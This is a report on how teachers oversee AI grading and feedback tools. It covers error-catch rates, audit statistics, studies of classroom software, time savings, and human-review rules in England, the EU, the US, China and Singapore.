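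### Planting errors and adding a second marker

A school could measure its own catch rate by having the software slip known mistakes into the grades that teachers check. It would have to correct any that teachers missed before students saw the grades. It would also need to plant a fair number of mistakes, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a teacher catches nine of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 66%. Pooling results across a department would be more reliable and would feel less like a test of one person.

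Planted errors measure how well teachers check the AI's work, but there is little evidence that they improve the checking. Dong and colleagues didn't tell their raters about the errors, so the study can't show whether a warning would have made the raters more alert. Teachers might learn more from seeing afterwards which mistakes they missed, particularly if most involved the same rubric line.

Another option is a second marker. If two teachers each catch 44% of mistakes and miss them independently, together they will catch about 69%. In practice they will probably catch fewer, because both are likely to miss the same difficult ones. The second teacher also must not see the first teacher's grade, because it would anchor their judgment just as the AI's grade anchored the first teacher's.

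The AI can also be the second marker. In *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025) compared human and AI scores on 70 handwritten university exams. They propose re-marking any exam where the gap between the two scores falls outside the range expected for 95% of exams. The human grades first, so the AI's score can't influence theirs. But this rule will flag roughly one exam in 20 however good or bad the marking is. It also measures each gap against the average gap, so it won't reveal an instructor who is too strict with everyone.

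### What a random audit can find

A school that lets teachers accept most AI grades can have someone re-mark a random sample of them. Suppose 2% of the accepted grades are wrong. Each randomly chosen grade has a 98% chance of being right, so for a large pool of grades:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − 0.98^(number of grades checked)

If 2% of the AI's grades are wrong, a teacher who checks 30 of them has about a 45% chance of finding at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking 149 grades. At two minutes per grade, this takes about five hours, or half an hour each if ten teachers share the work. If a teacher finds no errors in a sample of 30, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

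These figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrong grade. If the auditor sees the AI's grades while checking and catches only 44% of the mistakes, 30 checks will find at least one error about 23% of the time, and 149 checks about 73%. Auditors should therefore mark the work without seeing the AI's grade.

The chance of catching a mistake is slightly better in a small pool. If three of the maths teacher's 150 homework grades are wrong, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them 49% of the time. The teacher would have to check 95 grades to raise that chance to 95%, and by then checking all 150 would be almost as easy.

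An audit also corrects few mistakes by itself. If 40 of 2,000 accepted grades are wrong, checking 149 grades would find about three of the mistakes and leave about 37. The audit is useful because it prompts the school to look for the cause, such as one badly worded rubric line, and regrade every affected answer.

### Human markers make mistakes too

Defenders of AI marking can fairly reply that teachers' own grades are inconsistent. Olivos and colleagues cite evidence that earlier impressions of a student influence later marks, that marks differ before and after lunch, and that graders become less consistent during long sessions without a break. In Kim's *Where Student Teachers Struggle* (2026), 161 student teachers scored three argumentative texts by ninth-grade students on four criteria, and their accuracy depended on both the quality of the text and the criterion. Dong and colleagues'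 raters also disagreed before they had seen any AI scores. The median rater was 0.87 points from the group's consensus on the five-point scale, compared with 0.85 for the AI.

If researchers compare an AI with only one human marker, they will count that marker's quirks as the AI's mistakes. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) used two graders on university computer-science exams. On one exam, marked out of 35, one model's scores differed from each grader's by an average of 2.35 marks, but from the mean of the two graders' scores by only 1.84, so some of the apparent error came from the graders' disagreement with each other.

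A fair comparison would give the same work to teachers marking alone, to the AI alone and to teachers checking the AI's grades. It would judge all three against a mark agreed by several people who had not seen the AI's. By that standard, checking can improve accuracy even when teachers miss some mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists were more accurate with the AI, even though it led them to abandon some correct judgements. Dong and colleagues' raters also moved closer to the reference scores when they saw unaltered AI scores, though the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's commentary.

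The comparison should also include the direction of errors. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human totals on handwritten university exams, but the AI's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average. This difference hardly matters in the middle of a grade band, but it can change the result for a student at the boundary. The paper recommends using the AI to assist instructors, not replace them, when grading those students.

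Two methods with the same average error can also treat students differently. A tired teacher may underrate different students on different days. An AI that misreads a certain kind of answer will underrate every student who writes one, and may do it again on the next test. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar pattern, in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions left more systematic errors than people who worked alone. A school can look for such errors by comparing AI and human marks on each question across a year group.

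## Which tasks teachers hand over and which they keep

Teachers who check AI drafts will miss some mistakes, so it matters which tasks the software drafts. Most teachers tell researchers they would give it routine work and keep final grades and personal conversations for themselves. How they use a real tool is harder to summarise, partly because its designers have often already decided how to divide the work.

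### Levels of automation, or one task at a time

In the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), education researcher Inge Molenaar adapts the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Each level sets how much the teacher controls, how closely the teacher has to watch the software, and whether the software can alert the teacher to take back control. The table applies the levels to the maths teacher from the earlier sections, who has 150 homework answers to mark.

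| Level | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0. Teacher only | The teacher sets and marks everything. |
| 1. Teacher assistance | Software collects the answers and charts the results, and the teacher makes every decision. |
| 2. Partial automation | Software marks the answers while the teacher monitors all of its work. |
| 3. Conditional automation | Software marks the answers and picks each student's next problems, and calls the teacher when a student isn't progressing. |
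| 4. High automation | Software runs the whole algebra course and contacts the teacher only in exceptional cases. |
| 5. Full automation | Software runs all of the student's learning, in every subject. |

Molenaar puts Cognitive Tutor, a maths program that chooses problems and responds to each step, at level 3. In 2021 level 1 was the standard in OECD countries, and Molenaar thought full automation might never be appropriate in education. A student who spends an evening learning a topic from a chatbot is now under about as little teacher control as level 4 describes, whether or not the chatbot is good enough to work at that level.

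The scale is more useful for comparing products than for describing a teacher's week, because one teacher may use the same grader at level 4 for practice questions and level 1 for an exam. The definition of level 2 also relies on teachers being able to monitor everything the software does, but teachers who check an AI's work miss many of its mistakes.

The designers of the Lumilo smart glasses consider each task separately and ask whether to automate it, support the teacher in doing it, or leave it alone. In *Designing for Complementarity*, Holstein, McLaren and Aleven describe two mistakes. Over-automation takes away work that teachers want to do and makes it harder for them to set their own goals for a class. Under-automation leaves them with chores they would rather not do and limits how far they can adapt lessons to each student. Holstein and Aleven add that a person and an AI system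 need complementary strengths, because if both are good and bad at the same things, there is no reason to expect them to do better together.

Holstein, McLaren and Aleven used short comic strips to present 24 ideas for classroom software to 10 teachers and 14 students. The teachers' preferences didn't split clearly between routine work and judgement. Their favourite idea was a system that would tell them, just after they had helped a student, whether the explanation had worked. Teachers seldom find this out at present because students tend to say they understand when they don't, so the software would do a job that nobody is doing now.

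Most of the same teachers did not want to decide who is right when a student disputes the software's estimate of their skills, even though this task depends heavily on judgement. They thought it a poor use of their time, and one said, "I would just trust the tutor on this one." Students wanted the teacher to decide, because the teacher knows them better, and a teacher who used Lumilo had suggested the same thing. Another suggestion was for the software to settle the dispute without the teacher by giving the student a short quiz on the skill.

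### Choosing partners with Pair-Up

Pair-Up is a good example of a shared decision because its logs record both what the software suggested and what the teacher did. It lets a maths teacher move students between working alone and working in pairs at any point in a lesson. Students all start alone in Lynnette, the equation tutor. The teacher's screen shows a card for each student with their progress, estimated skills and a symbol for states such as being idle or making many errors.

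If a student is making slow progress on equations with brackets, Pair-Up highlights that student as a possible "Solver" and suggests a classmate who is stronger on that skill as the "Tutor". The teacher can accept the suggestion, choose someone else or leave the student to work alone. If the teacher pairs two students, they solve three equations together by chat, and the software coaches the Tutor, who coaches the Solver. They go back to working alone when they finish, or earlier if the teacher separates them.

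*Pair-Up* (Yang, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) studied how five teachers paired students with the help of software suggestions, across 22 lessons with 199 students at one American school. Teachers followed the suggestions in 48% of their pairings, but individual rates ranged from 23% to 86%. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any one teacher shares the decision with the software.

The teachers departed from the software's suggestions mostly because of things it had no data on. One thought about splitting up a suggested pair because the two students didn't get along. Another sometimes overrode a suggestion just to see how certain students would work together. A third preferred to pair students by hand, having taught them long enough to know who needed help with what.

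Teachers who know their students well may still overlook some of them. Teachers never paired 20 of the students, and those 20 had more trouble than the rest when working alone. They made an error or asked for a hint on their first try at 23% of steps, compared with 15% for the others, and they took longer over each step. The teachers may have had good reasons, such as knowing that a student works badly with others, or having already helped that student themselves. They may also have overlooked some of these students. The logs don't show which explanation applies, but a reminder about students who are struggling and have no partner would add very little to the teacher's work.

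Partners don't always help much, either. When the researchers coded the students' chat, only 13% of it involved explaining the maths or asking for an explanation. Students spent much of the rest working out who their partner was or passing on answers.

Teachers' stated preferences also depend on whether they have used such a tool. Yang, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *Surveying teachers’ preferences and boundaries regarding human-AI control in dynamic pairing*, showed 54 maths teachers storyboards of possible systems. The teachers wanted the AI to propose pairs, explain its choices and warn them about risky pairs. They hesitated to let it pair students automatically, even when they were busy. But two of the five teachers who had used Pair-Up in class wanted it to make all the pairs, leaving them to review and confirm. A teacher who confirms ten pairs with one tap while walking to a student's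 desk still formally makes the decision, but has handed most of it to the AI.

Students gave different answers about choosing partners depending on the question. After the Pair-Up lessons, 59% said they wished they could have chosen their partner, and 8% said they did not. In *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ten students ranked seven ways of choosing partners. On average, they put "teacher decides" first and "students decide" last, saying that people would pick their friends and never do the work.

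These were different students, and ten is a small sample. Still, both results can be true, because a student may want a say over one particular partner, especially one identified only by an alias, without wanting everyone in the class to choose. The 15 teachers who did the same ranking preferred to assign partners and let students pick their roles. Both groups' favourite way to decide when to start was for students to press a "ready to collaborate" button and the teacher then to start the activity.

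### Comments on drafts

Teachers seem happier to share first comments on a draft with AI than any other marking task, partly because AI is fast. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* cites a 2025 survey of 254 school teachers, most of whom valued immediate feedback but couldn't give it because of their workload and patchy access to digital tools. An English teacher in the paper's own study normally took two to three weeks to return written work.

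The study tested Colleague AI, a platform that writes rubrics, scores students' work and drafts comments. Nineteen teachers in Washington state used it in 33 classrooms, where students handed in 936 pieces of work. The teachers often described the comments as a helpful first draft, but they trusted the scores less. One found that the AI had marked some students out of 20 on a 10-point assessment. Another saw students lose points for things that weren't in the rubric.

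The survey results were more mixed than those descriptions suggest. While 57% of respondents said the AI's feedback was clear and actionable for the teacher, the students or both, 42% said it wasn't useful, with 24% calling it vague or unhelpful and 18% calling it incorrect or misleading. Only 13 of the 19 teachers replied, so 42% represents five or six people.

Despite these doubts, the AI graded almost everything. The median share of submitted work with an AI grade was 92.2%. It is tempting to conclude that teachers complain about AI scores and then use them anyway, but the figure doesn't show that:

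- The teachers had joined a pilot in order to test the grader, and two of its seven weeks were devoted to grading.
- Students could start the AI grading themselves.
- A piece of work counted as AI-graded even if the teacher ignored the score.

The 92.2% is how often the AI produced a grade. The paper doesn't report how many scores teachers changed before returning the work, so it's unclear how often they relied on the AI's grade. Logging the AI's score next to the teacher's final score would show this, as Pair-Up's logs did for partners.

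Teachers were more willing to hand over rubrics. More than 60% used a rubric the AI had written, usually after minor changes, and none reported major ones. About a quarter didn't try the feature. Rubrics deserve at least as much care as comments, since a mistake in a rubric affects the whole class.

CyberScholar, a writing assistant, bases its feedback on the teacher's rubric. *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (Zheldibayeva, de Oliveira Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) follows five teachers and 143 students aged roughly 12 to 17 at five American schools. Students wrote a draft, asked for AI comments and star ratings on each part of the rubric, and revised. Teachers reported spending less time on repetitive comments, so they could concentrate on students' arguments, coherence and reasoning. All five said they would recommend the tool to other teachers.

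The students' accounts suggest that the AI commented on ideas as well as mechanics, though this division seemed to leave ideas to the teacher. A history student said the feedback taught the class that a conclusion should explain why a project matters as well as restate its points. This is good advice, but it concerns argument rather than mechanics. A general-purpose model will comment on reasoning as readily as on punctuation, so a teacher who wants to keep that part of the work has to instruct the software not to comment on it.

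One teacher thought the AI had already gone too far by suggesting specific topics for students to investigate, and wrote that students "still need to do the heavy intellectual lifting." A 2026 review by Fesler and colleagues, summarised by Zheldibayeva and colleagues, gives this worry some support. Of more than 800 studies of AI in schools, only 20 gave good evidence of cause and effect. In those, AI tools often improved students' performance, but the gains frequently shrank when students had to work without the AI. The CyberScholar study wasn't designed to measure learning, so it can't show whether this happened to its students.

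Sometimes it helped when the teacher and the AI did the same job. One student had refused to believe a teacher's comments about abrupt transitions between paragraphs. When the AI made the same criticism, the student decided there must be a problem and worked to fix it. Under a strict division of labour, the student would have received only one of the two comments.

Another teacher felt the lack of comments linking a draft to the student's earlier work or to recent lessons, which the AI couldn't make. A teacher can tell a student, for example, that this draft explains its points better than the last one, or that an idea from Tuesday's lesson would fit here.

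### Final grades

Teachers agree more about who should decide grades that count. An engineering teacher in the Colleague AI pilot compared the AI to a new teaching assistant that gives quick first comments, adding, "I still review and make final grading decisions." Other teachers described this oversight as essential to their work, and many didn't see it as a burden.

Teachers usually keep final grades because of concerns about accuracy. Those concerns were justified at one CyberScholar school, where students resubmitted essays unchanged and got different ratings. "It made me unsure of what score my paper should have actually gotten," one wrote. Newer models should give more consistent scores, and the best AI system on the Swiss physics exam already came close to the human markers' totals. If accuracy were the only objection, teachers might hand over more grading each year.

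Some students also object to AI grading because they want to know that their teacher is reading their work. When a science teacher in the Colleague AI pilot asked a class whether the AI could grade all their work, every student said no. They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions. A more accurate model wouldn't address that, and the teacher already thought the AI's feedback was better than their own. Students did like the idea of using an AI score as a private check before handing work in.

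Teachers differ over how much of the grading the AI may do. Some would let it apply a clear rubric and then check the result themselves, as one teacher in the Pakistani interview study was comfortable doing. Others want only its comments. On practice work, a school can avoid this disagreement by switching off the AI's score, and a teacher who distrusts the scores but likes the comments would lose little. *Implementation Considerations* describes a 1986 experiment by Ruth Butler and Mordecai Nisan in which sixth-graders who got comments without grades were more motivated, and did better work, than those who got grades with or without comments.

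Star ratings don't always need to be hidden from students. A teacher using CyberScholar found that students treated the stars as feedback and were encouraged when a revision earned more stars. This probably depends on students knowing that the stars won't appear on a report.

### Students with special needs

There is much less evidence here, and most of it concerns pairing students rather than marking. One of the Pair-Up teachers had a special education class of seven, all with individual education plans. The teacher paired everyone at the same time to give the students fewer changes to manage and to avoid repeating the instructions. The teacher worried that some students would find it hard to switch back and forth between activities, but still thought the benefits outweighed the problems.

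The special education teacher wanted more guidance from the software on when to pair and separate students, and suggested a sound to reward correct steps. The teacher also liked partners to be anonymous, since classmates might tease a student for being the "Tutor". One teacher can't represent special education, but these requests suggest that students' needs affect the design of the help more than the amount of it.

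Teachers may need to keep some decisions even when handing them over works well for most students. The "ready to collaborate" button was popular, but one teacher who ranked it pointed out that students who need extra support might not know when they are ready. The teacher still has to notice when a student never presses it.

Marking raises a similar problem, because a student's plan may set different goals from those of the class, and an AI grader given only the class rubric can't account for them. The problem can also affect students without such plans. An engineering teacher in the Colleague AI pilot complained that the AI applied standards beyond the students' current skill level. A teacher could give the grader a separate rubric for one student, but this would send details of that student's needs to a software company, so the school should first decide whether to allow it.

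The number of comments also matters. Some struggling students in the pilot gained confidence from getting private feedback before they shared their work. Others found it too much, and their teacher wanted a way to limit the feedback to a few points. The teacher is well placed to choose those points, because a student with 12 problems in an essay may be able to work on only two of them this week.

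### Pastoral matters

Teachers are most reluctant to share the personal side of the job with AI. *Exploring Teachers' Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey in which teachers compared tasks by how well AI could complement a human. Out of a total of 1, school administration received 0.82 and educational work 0.18. Guidance about life and relationships with parents ranked last among the individual tasks.

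These scores are relative. A large share for administration leaves little for other tasks, so a score near zero doesn't mean that teachers would refuse all help with a task. Some teachers told the OECD that they use AI to write feedback or messages to parents. A teacher can let a chatbot tidy the wording of an email about missed homework and still decide whether to send it, or whether a phone call would be kinder.

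Teachers and students both disliked the idea of software that encourages a frustrated student. A teacher in the *Designing for Complementarity* sessions thought it was "trying to [do] the teacher's job". Students preferred to hear encouragement from a person, if at all. "No emotional responses, please," said one, asking the AI to stick to facts. Chatbots have since become far more fluent, which may make their encouragement more convincing to some students and more irritating to others.

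The same teachers were keen for software to tell them when a student was frustrated, as long as they could respond themselves, much as the teacher in the Lumilo trial did after an alert led to a conversation about a break-up. Several students, however, found alerts about their emotions "really creepy", and the idea students liked best was a system that asks permission before sharing certain information. Teachers generally agreed that it should ask before reporting a feeling such as frustration. One student would sometimes want the teacher to know about a feeling but not act on it.

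Neither group wanted students to be able to hide everything. One student said there shouldn't be a blanket option to conceal it when the AI detects that someone is "really, really struggling". Asking students first would also work badly for the safety flags discussed earlier, because a student in danger may say no.

### How much time it saves

A teacher who hands over first drafts of comments hopes to get an evening back. Whether that happens depends mostly on how carefully the teacher reads. The saving is:

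minutes saved = number of essays × (minutes by hand − minutes reading each draft − share fixed × minutes per fix)

Suppose a teacher has 30 essays that each take five minutes to mark by hand, or 150 minutes in all. If AI drafts the comments, the teacher fixes 22% of them, as teachers did in the Tutoria logs, and each fix takes three minutes. All the numbers except the 22% are invented.

| | Quick reading (1.5 minutes each) | Careful reading (4 minutes each) |
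| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading 30 drafts | 45 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Fixing 22% of them | about 20 minutes | about 20 minutes |
| Total | about 65 minutes | about 140 minutes |
| Saved | about 85 minutes | about 10 minutes |

The quick reader saves more than half the time, but the saving is tiny for the careful reader and disappears at about 4.3 minutes a draft. The quick reader's 1.5 minutes is probably too short to check a draft properly. Most people need about two minutes just to read a 500-word essay, so the quick reader must be approving some comments without reading all of the work they describe. The 22% also favours the quick reader, because someone who reads more carefully would probably find more to fix.

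The calculation leaves out the time it takes to set up the assignment. A teacher who reads carefully and spends 20 minutes entering the question, adjusting the rubric and trying it on a few essays ends up ten minutes behind. If the teacher uses the same assignment with five classes, those 20 minutes are spread across 150 essays, so the set-up time matters much less. In the Colleague AI pilot, researchers coded 29 remarks from teachers about difficulties in setting up assessments, rubrics or assignments, and nine about the potential to save time. The teachers were learning to use a new platform, so some of those difficulties should fade with practice.

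Much of the evidence that AI saves teachers time comes from teachers' own impressions. The CyberScholar teacher who let students consult the AI before handing in a draft wrote that it "seems to save some time and effort", but nobody timed the difference. A Pair-Up teacher with a tablet said that pairing two students took moments, whereas arranging help in a normal class might take five minutes. The special education teacher, who used a desktop computer, found the class harder to manage than usual. A maths teacher in the Colleague AI pilot said the comments saved time only if they matched what the teacher would have written, because "otherwise I have to re-do it anyway".

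Measured savings are smaller than the quick reader's. A saving like the Belgian graders' on maths tests would cut the 150 minutes by about 35, though the true figure could be anywhere from two minutes to about an hour. Eedi's tutors got through only a few more chats an hour with AI drafts, and the Princeton teaching assistants spent longer on comments when they had AI drafts. None of these people were schoolteachers marking essays at home, so the figures are only a rough guide to what such teachers might save.

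Fesler and colleagues' review also found that AI can cut the time teachers spend planning lessons. AI's lesson plans are easier to check than its marking, because a teacher can read one plan and use it with 30 students but has to check 30 comments against 30 different pieces of work.

Teachers also put some of the saved time back into teaching. The CyberScholar teacher who mentioned saving effort described the AI's comments mainly as an extra round of feedback that there would otherwise have been no time to give. In that class, the students got more help and the teacher may have worked almost as long. The software might therefore satisfy a head teacher who wants students to get feedback while they still remember the essay, but it would disappoint one who wants to shorten the working week.

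## Decisions that laws and exam rules reserve for people

A history teacher in England who marks A-level coursework may run the essays through an AI grader if the school allows it, but must still read every essay in full. This rule comes from *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) by the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the UK's largest exam boards and sets rules for the schools that run their assessments. An AI tool "cannot be the sole marker", and the teacher has to decide the mark whatever the tool suggests.

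JCQ's rule does not allow routing for coursework, because the teacher must read all of it. In the Stockholm team's test, routing would have let the teacher leave 151 of 180 exam answers unread. Few other rules are this strict. Many require only that a person can step in, and some only recommend it.

### Why England's exam regulator wants a human marker

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, told all exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, partly because those rules already required human judgement in marking. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual also acted out of caution. In a policy paper on AI, Ofqual (2024) argued that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair,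 in a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year.

The rule applies only to marking by AI. Ofqual does not count a program as AI if human experts have set out exactly how it should mark and it can't adapt beyond that. The Texas scoring engine, which learned from answers that people had scored, would probably count as AI, in which case Ofqual would not accept its scores unless a person had also read the answers.

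It is less clear how much human marking would be enough. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) considers designs in which people re-mark every answer, re-mark only some, or just monitor the statistics. Williamson treats the use of AI as the "sole or primary marker" as non-compliant, but leaves open how much human involvement would make someone properly accountable. JCQ's rule settles this for work that schools mark themselves.

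Williamson also explains why high agreement with human markers would not be enough. An AI grader can agree with people for the wrong reasons, do worse for some groups of students, or report a confidence that doesn't match its accuracy. If people mark less, the exam system may also lose the expertise it needs to check the AI, and students may learn to write for the software.

Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, has given reasons for human marking that would apply even if an AI graded accurately. He argued in Tes that students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their exams. He also told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Students can now challenge a mark and ask for a second human review. Bauckham thought such appeals would be "complex and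 difficult" if an AI had been the primary marker.

The e-Assessment Association, a trade body for assessment technology, wants regulation to move faster. Its *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, which is a fair challenge to anyone who compares AI with a perfect human marker. It also describes a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers and sent the less certain ones to people. But at 91%, about 4,500 of 50,000 answers would get a different mark from the benchmark, and the association doesn't report how large the differences were or how many of those answers were sent to people.

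Ofqual revised its policy on 16 July 2026 and promised to enable "safe AI driven innovation and growth". Its regulatory approach nevertheless "remains the same", according to a notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

Ofqual encourages AI for quality assurance, where a person marks first and software checks for marks that seem wrong. This could make grades more reliable, but it adds a step to human marking, so it is unlikely to cut exam boards' marking costs by much.

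### Guidance from England's Department for Education

Teachers in England have much more freedom to use AI on work that doesn't count towards a qualification. The Department for Education's guidance lets them use generative AI for tasks such as planning lessons and giving feedback, and its 2025 training materials suggest using it for low-stakes marking. Teachers should check what the AI produces, and they and their school stay responsible for it. No rule requires a person to approve every comment on a practice essay.

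The Department's product safety standards are non-statutory, so a supplier can lawfully sell a chatbot that fails to meet them. Schools have a somewhat stronger reason to follow the standards, because the Department's statutory safeguarding guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, refers schools to them. Schools must "have regard to" that guidance, meaning they must consider it and need a good reason to depart from it, but the reference does not make each standard a legal duty.

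A school can write the standards into its supplier's contract, which makes them binding on that supplier without waiting for Parliament to legislate. The contract could also set a time limit that the standards don't give, such as requiring alerts to reach the safeguarding lead within ten minutes.

### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets stricter rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026), a non-binding guide for educators, lists four such uses in education:

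- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning students to one
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers what they learn next
- assessing what level of education a student should get or can access
- watching for prohibited behaviour during tests.

An AI grader falls under the second use, and a maths tutor that chooses each student's next problem probably does too. The Commission's guide also describes "behavioural monitoring" in general as high-risk, but the Act's wording covers only monitoring during tests. Software that looks for signs of self-harm in chatbot messages doesn't clearly fit any of the four uses.

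A system on the list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence a decision. One example is a tool that improves the wording of something a person has drafted, which could include a teacher's comment. Another is a tool that checks a teacher's finished grades for departures from the teacher's usual pattern. This resembles the quality assurance Ofqual favours, so both sets of rules are least restrictive when AI is used after a person has done the marking.

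The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which means automatically using their personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their behaviour or performance. An AI tutor that keeps a model of each student's skills probably does this. The European Commission's final guidance on classification should make borderline cases like these clearer. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which includes practical examples, on 19 May and took comments until 23 July.

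### What the Act asks of developers and schools

Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot when it goes wrong, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

For an AI grader, the teacher must therefore be able to change any grade, but Article 14 doesn't require the teacher to approve each one. In Baum and Laux's terms, the first role is a switch and the second is a gate. A system that sends only uncertain grades to the teacher could comply with Article 14 and still break JCQ's rule.

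Article 26 covers "deployers", which here usually means schools. A school must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a student who receives a significant adverse decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's part in it.

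A school that makes a general-purpose chatbot its official grader changes the product's intended purpose and may take on a developer's duties as well. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a system high-risk in this way counts as its provider. It is unclear how strictly authorities would apply this to a teacher with a well-written prompt, but a school is safer with a product that its developer designed and documented for grading.

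None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's guide for educators, completed in November 2025, still gives that date. The July amendments moved the date for education to 2 December 2027, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

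The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Schools and developers previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

Some AI graders may have even longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, reports that the amendments also clarify a grace period. Under the Act as first passed, systems already on the market before the rules applied were covered only if their design later changed significantly, but systems meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. A state school could therefore use an older grader for some time before the high-risk rules applied to it.

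### Emotions in the classroom

The ban on inferring students' emotions has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers education at every level, online or in person, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. According to the Commission's examples, a person may choose to learn a language at home with an app that reads emotions, but a school may not require students to use it. A school may also track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but not to detect anxiety.

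Software that infers students' interest or attention from their faces is also illegal in EU schools, even if the teacher is free to ignore it. Under the high-risk rules, by contrast, oversight by a competent person is part of what makes a system acceptable. Emotion alerts such as Dash4Emotion's would be banned if they relied on students' faces or voices.

The Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The ban therefore doesn't cover a detector that labels a student "struggling" because of six wrong steps in algebra, or a classifier that reads the words of a chatbot message, since neither uses such data.

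### When a teacher's approval counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives students in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all with safeguards. The preamble adds that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern children.

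A hint about minus signs has no significant effect on a student, so software can give it without a teacher. A decision about a university place clearly does have a significant effect, and Europe's data protection authorities use it as an example in their guidelines. The effect of a class grade depends on how the grade is used. If the maths teacher's end-of-year grade decides which class a student joins, and that class limits which exam the student can take, the student can reasonably argue that the effect is significant.

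Involving a person takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the involvement is meaningful. Under the authorities' guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token gesture is not enough. If software sorts 30 students into maths sets, a teacher who just opens the list and presses "confirm" is not meaningfully involved. A teacher who compares the list with the students' work and reconsiders two of the placements is meaningfully involved, even if they then approve the list unchanged.

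The EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores made token human approval of automated results legally riskier. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. A court might reason similarly about an AI grade that teachers almost always accept, but none has yet ruled on this.

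When England cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and it lowered nearly 40% of them. Ofqual said this was not automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. Teachers had supplied the model's inputs, but they couldn't reverse its results. After protests, the government restored the teachers' grades within days.

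UK law now differs from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". They generally allow such decisions, even significant ones, if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

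Under data protection law alone, a British school could let software assign maths sets and involve a person only when a student objects. The school would have less freedom if the software used information about a student's disability. Exam boards in England must follow Ofqual's rules, whatever data protection law allows.

### The United States

No general US federal law requires a person to review an AI grade. In July 2025 the US Department of Education advised schools by letter on spending federal money on AI. One of the letter's principles is that AI should support educators and not replace them, but the letter is guidance and doesn't specify who must check what.

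Federal rules much older than AI graders reserve some decisions about students for people. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a group of people that includes the parents must decide the placement of a child with a disability. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that public schools must tell a student facing a short suspension what they are accused of and let them respond. A school could use software to find evidence, but a person must still hear the student's side.

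California's Education Code makes the teacher's grade final unless there is a mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetence. It doesn't set out how the teacher must decide the grade, so a teacher who adopts an AI's grade without reading the work has arguably still determined it, though a parent might call that incompetence.

California also has one of the most precise definitions of human review. Privacy regulations that the state finalised in 2025 cover significant automated decisions, which in education include admission, diplomas, suspension and expulsion. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from January 2027. The regulations don't cover public schools, so most Californian students won't benefit from them at school.

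A 2025 Nevada law bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers, though staff can still use it for administrative support. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026 but let each district decide whether teachers must review every AI grade.

### China and Singapore

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. In guidelines published in May 2025, a committee of the Ministry of Education told teachers not to let generative AI replace them in their core teaching role. The guidelines also restrict students' use and bar primary pupils from using open-ended generative tools on their own.

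Students in Singapore depend more on the design choices and internal rules of the ministry that runs most schools than on a personal right to a human decision. The ministry's ethics framework for AI in education is based on agency, inclusivity, fairness and safety. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act has no equivalent of Article 22, and it doesn't apply to public agencies.

### Which decisions need a person

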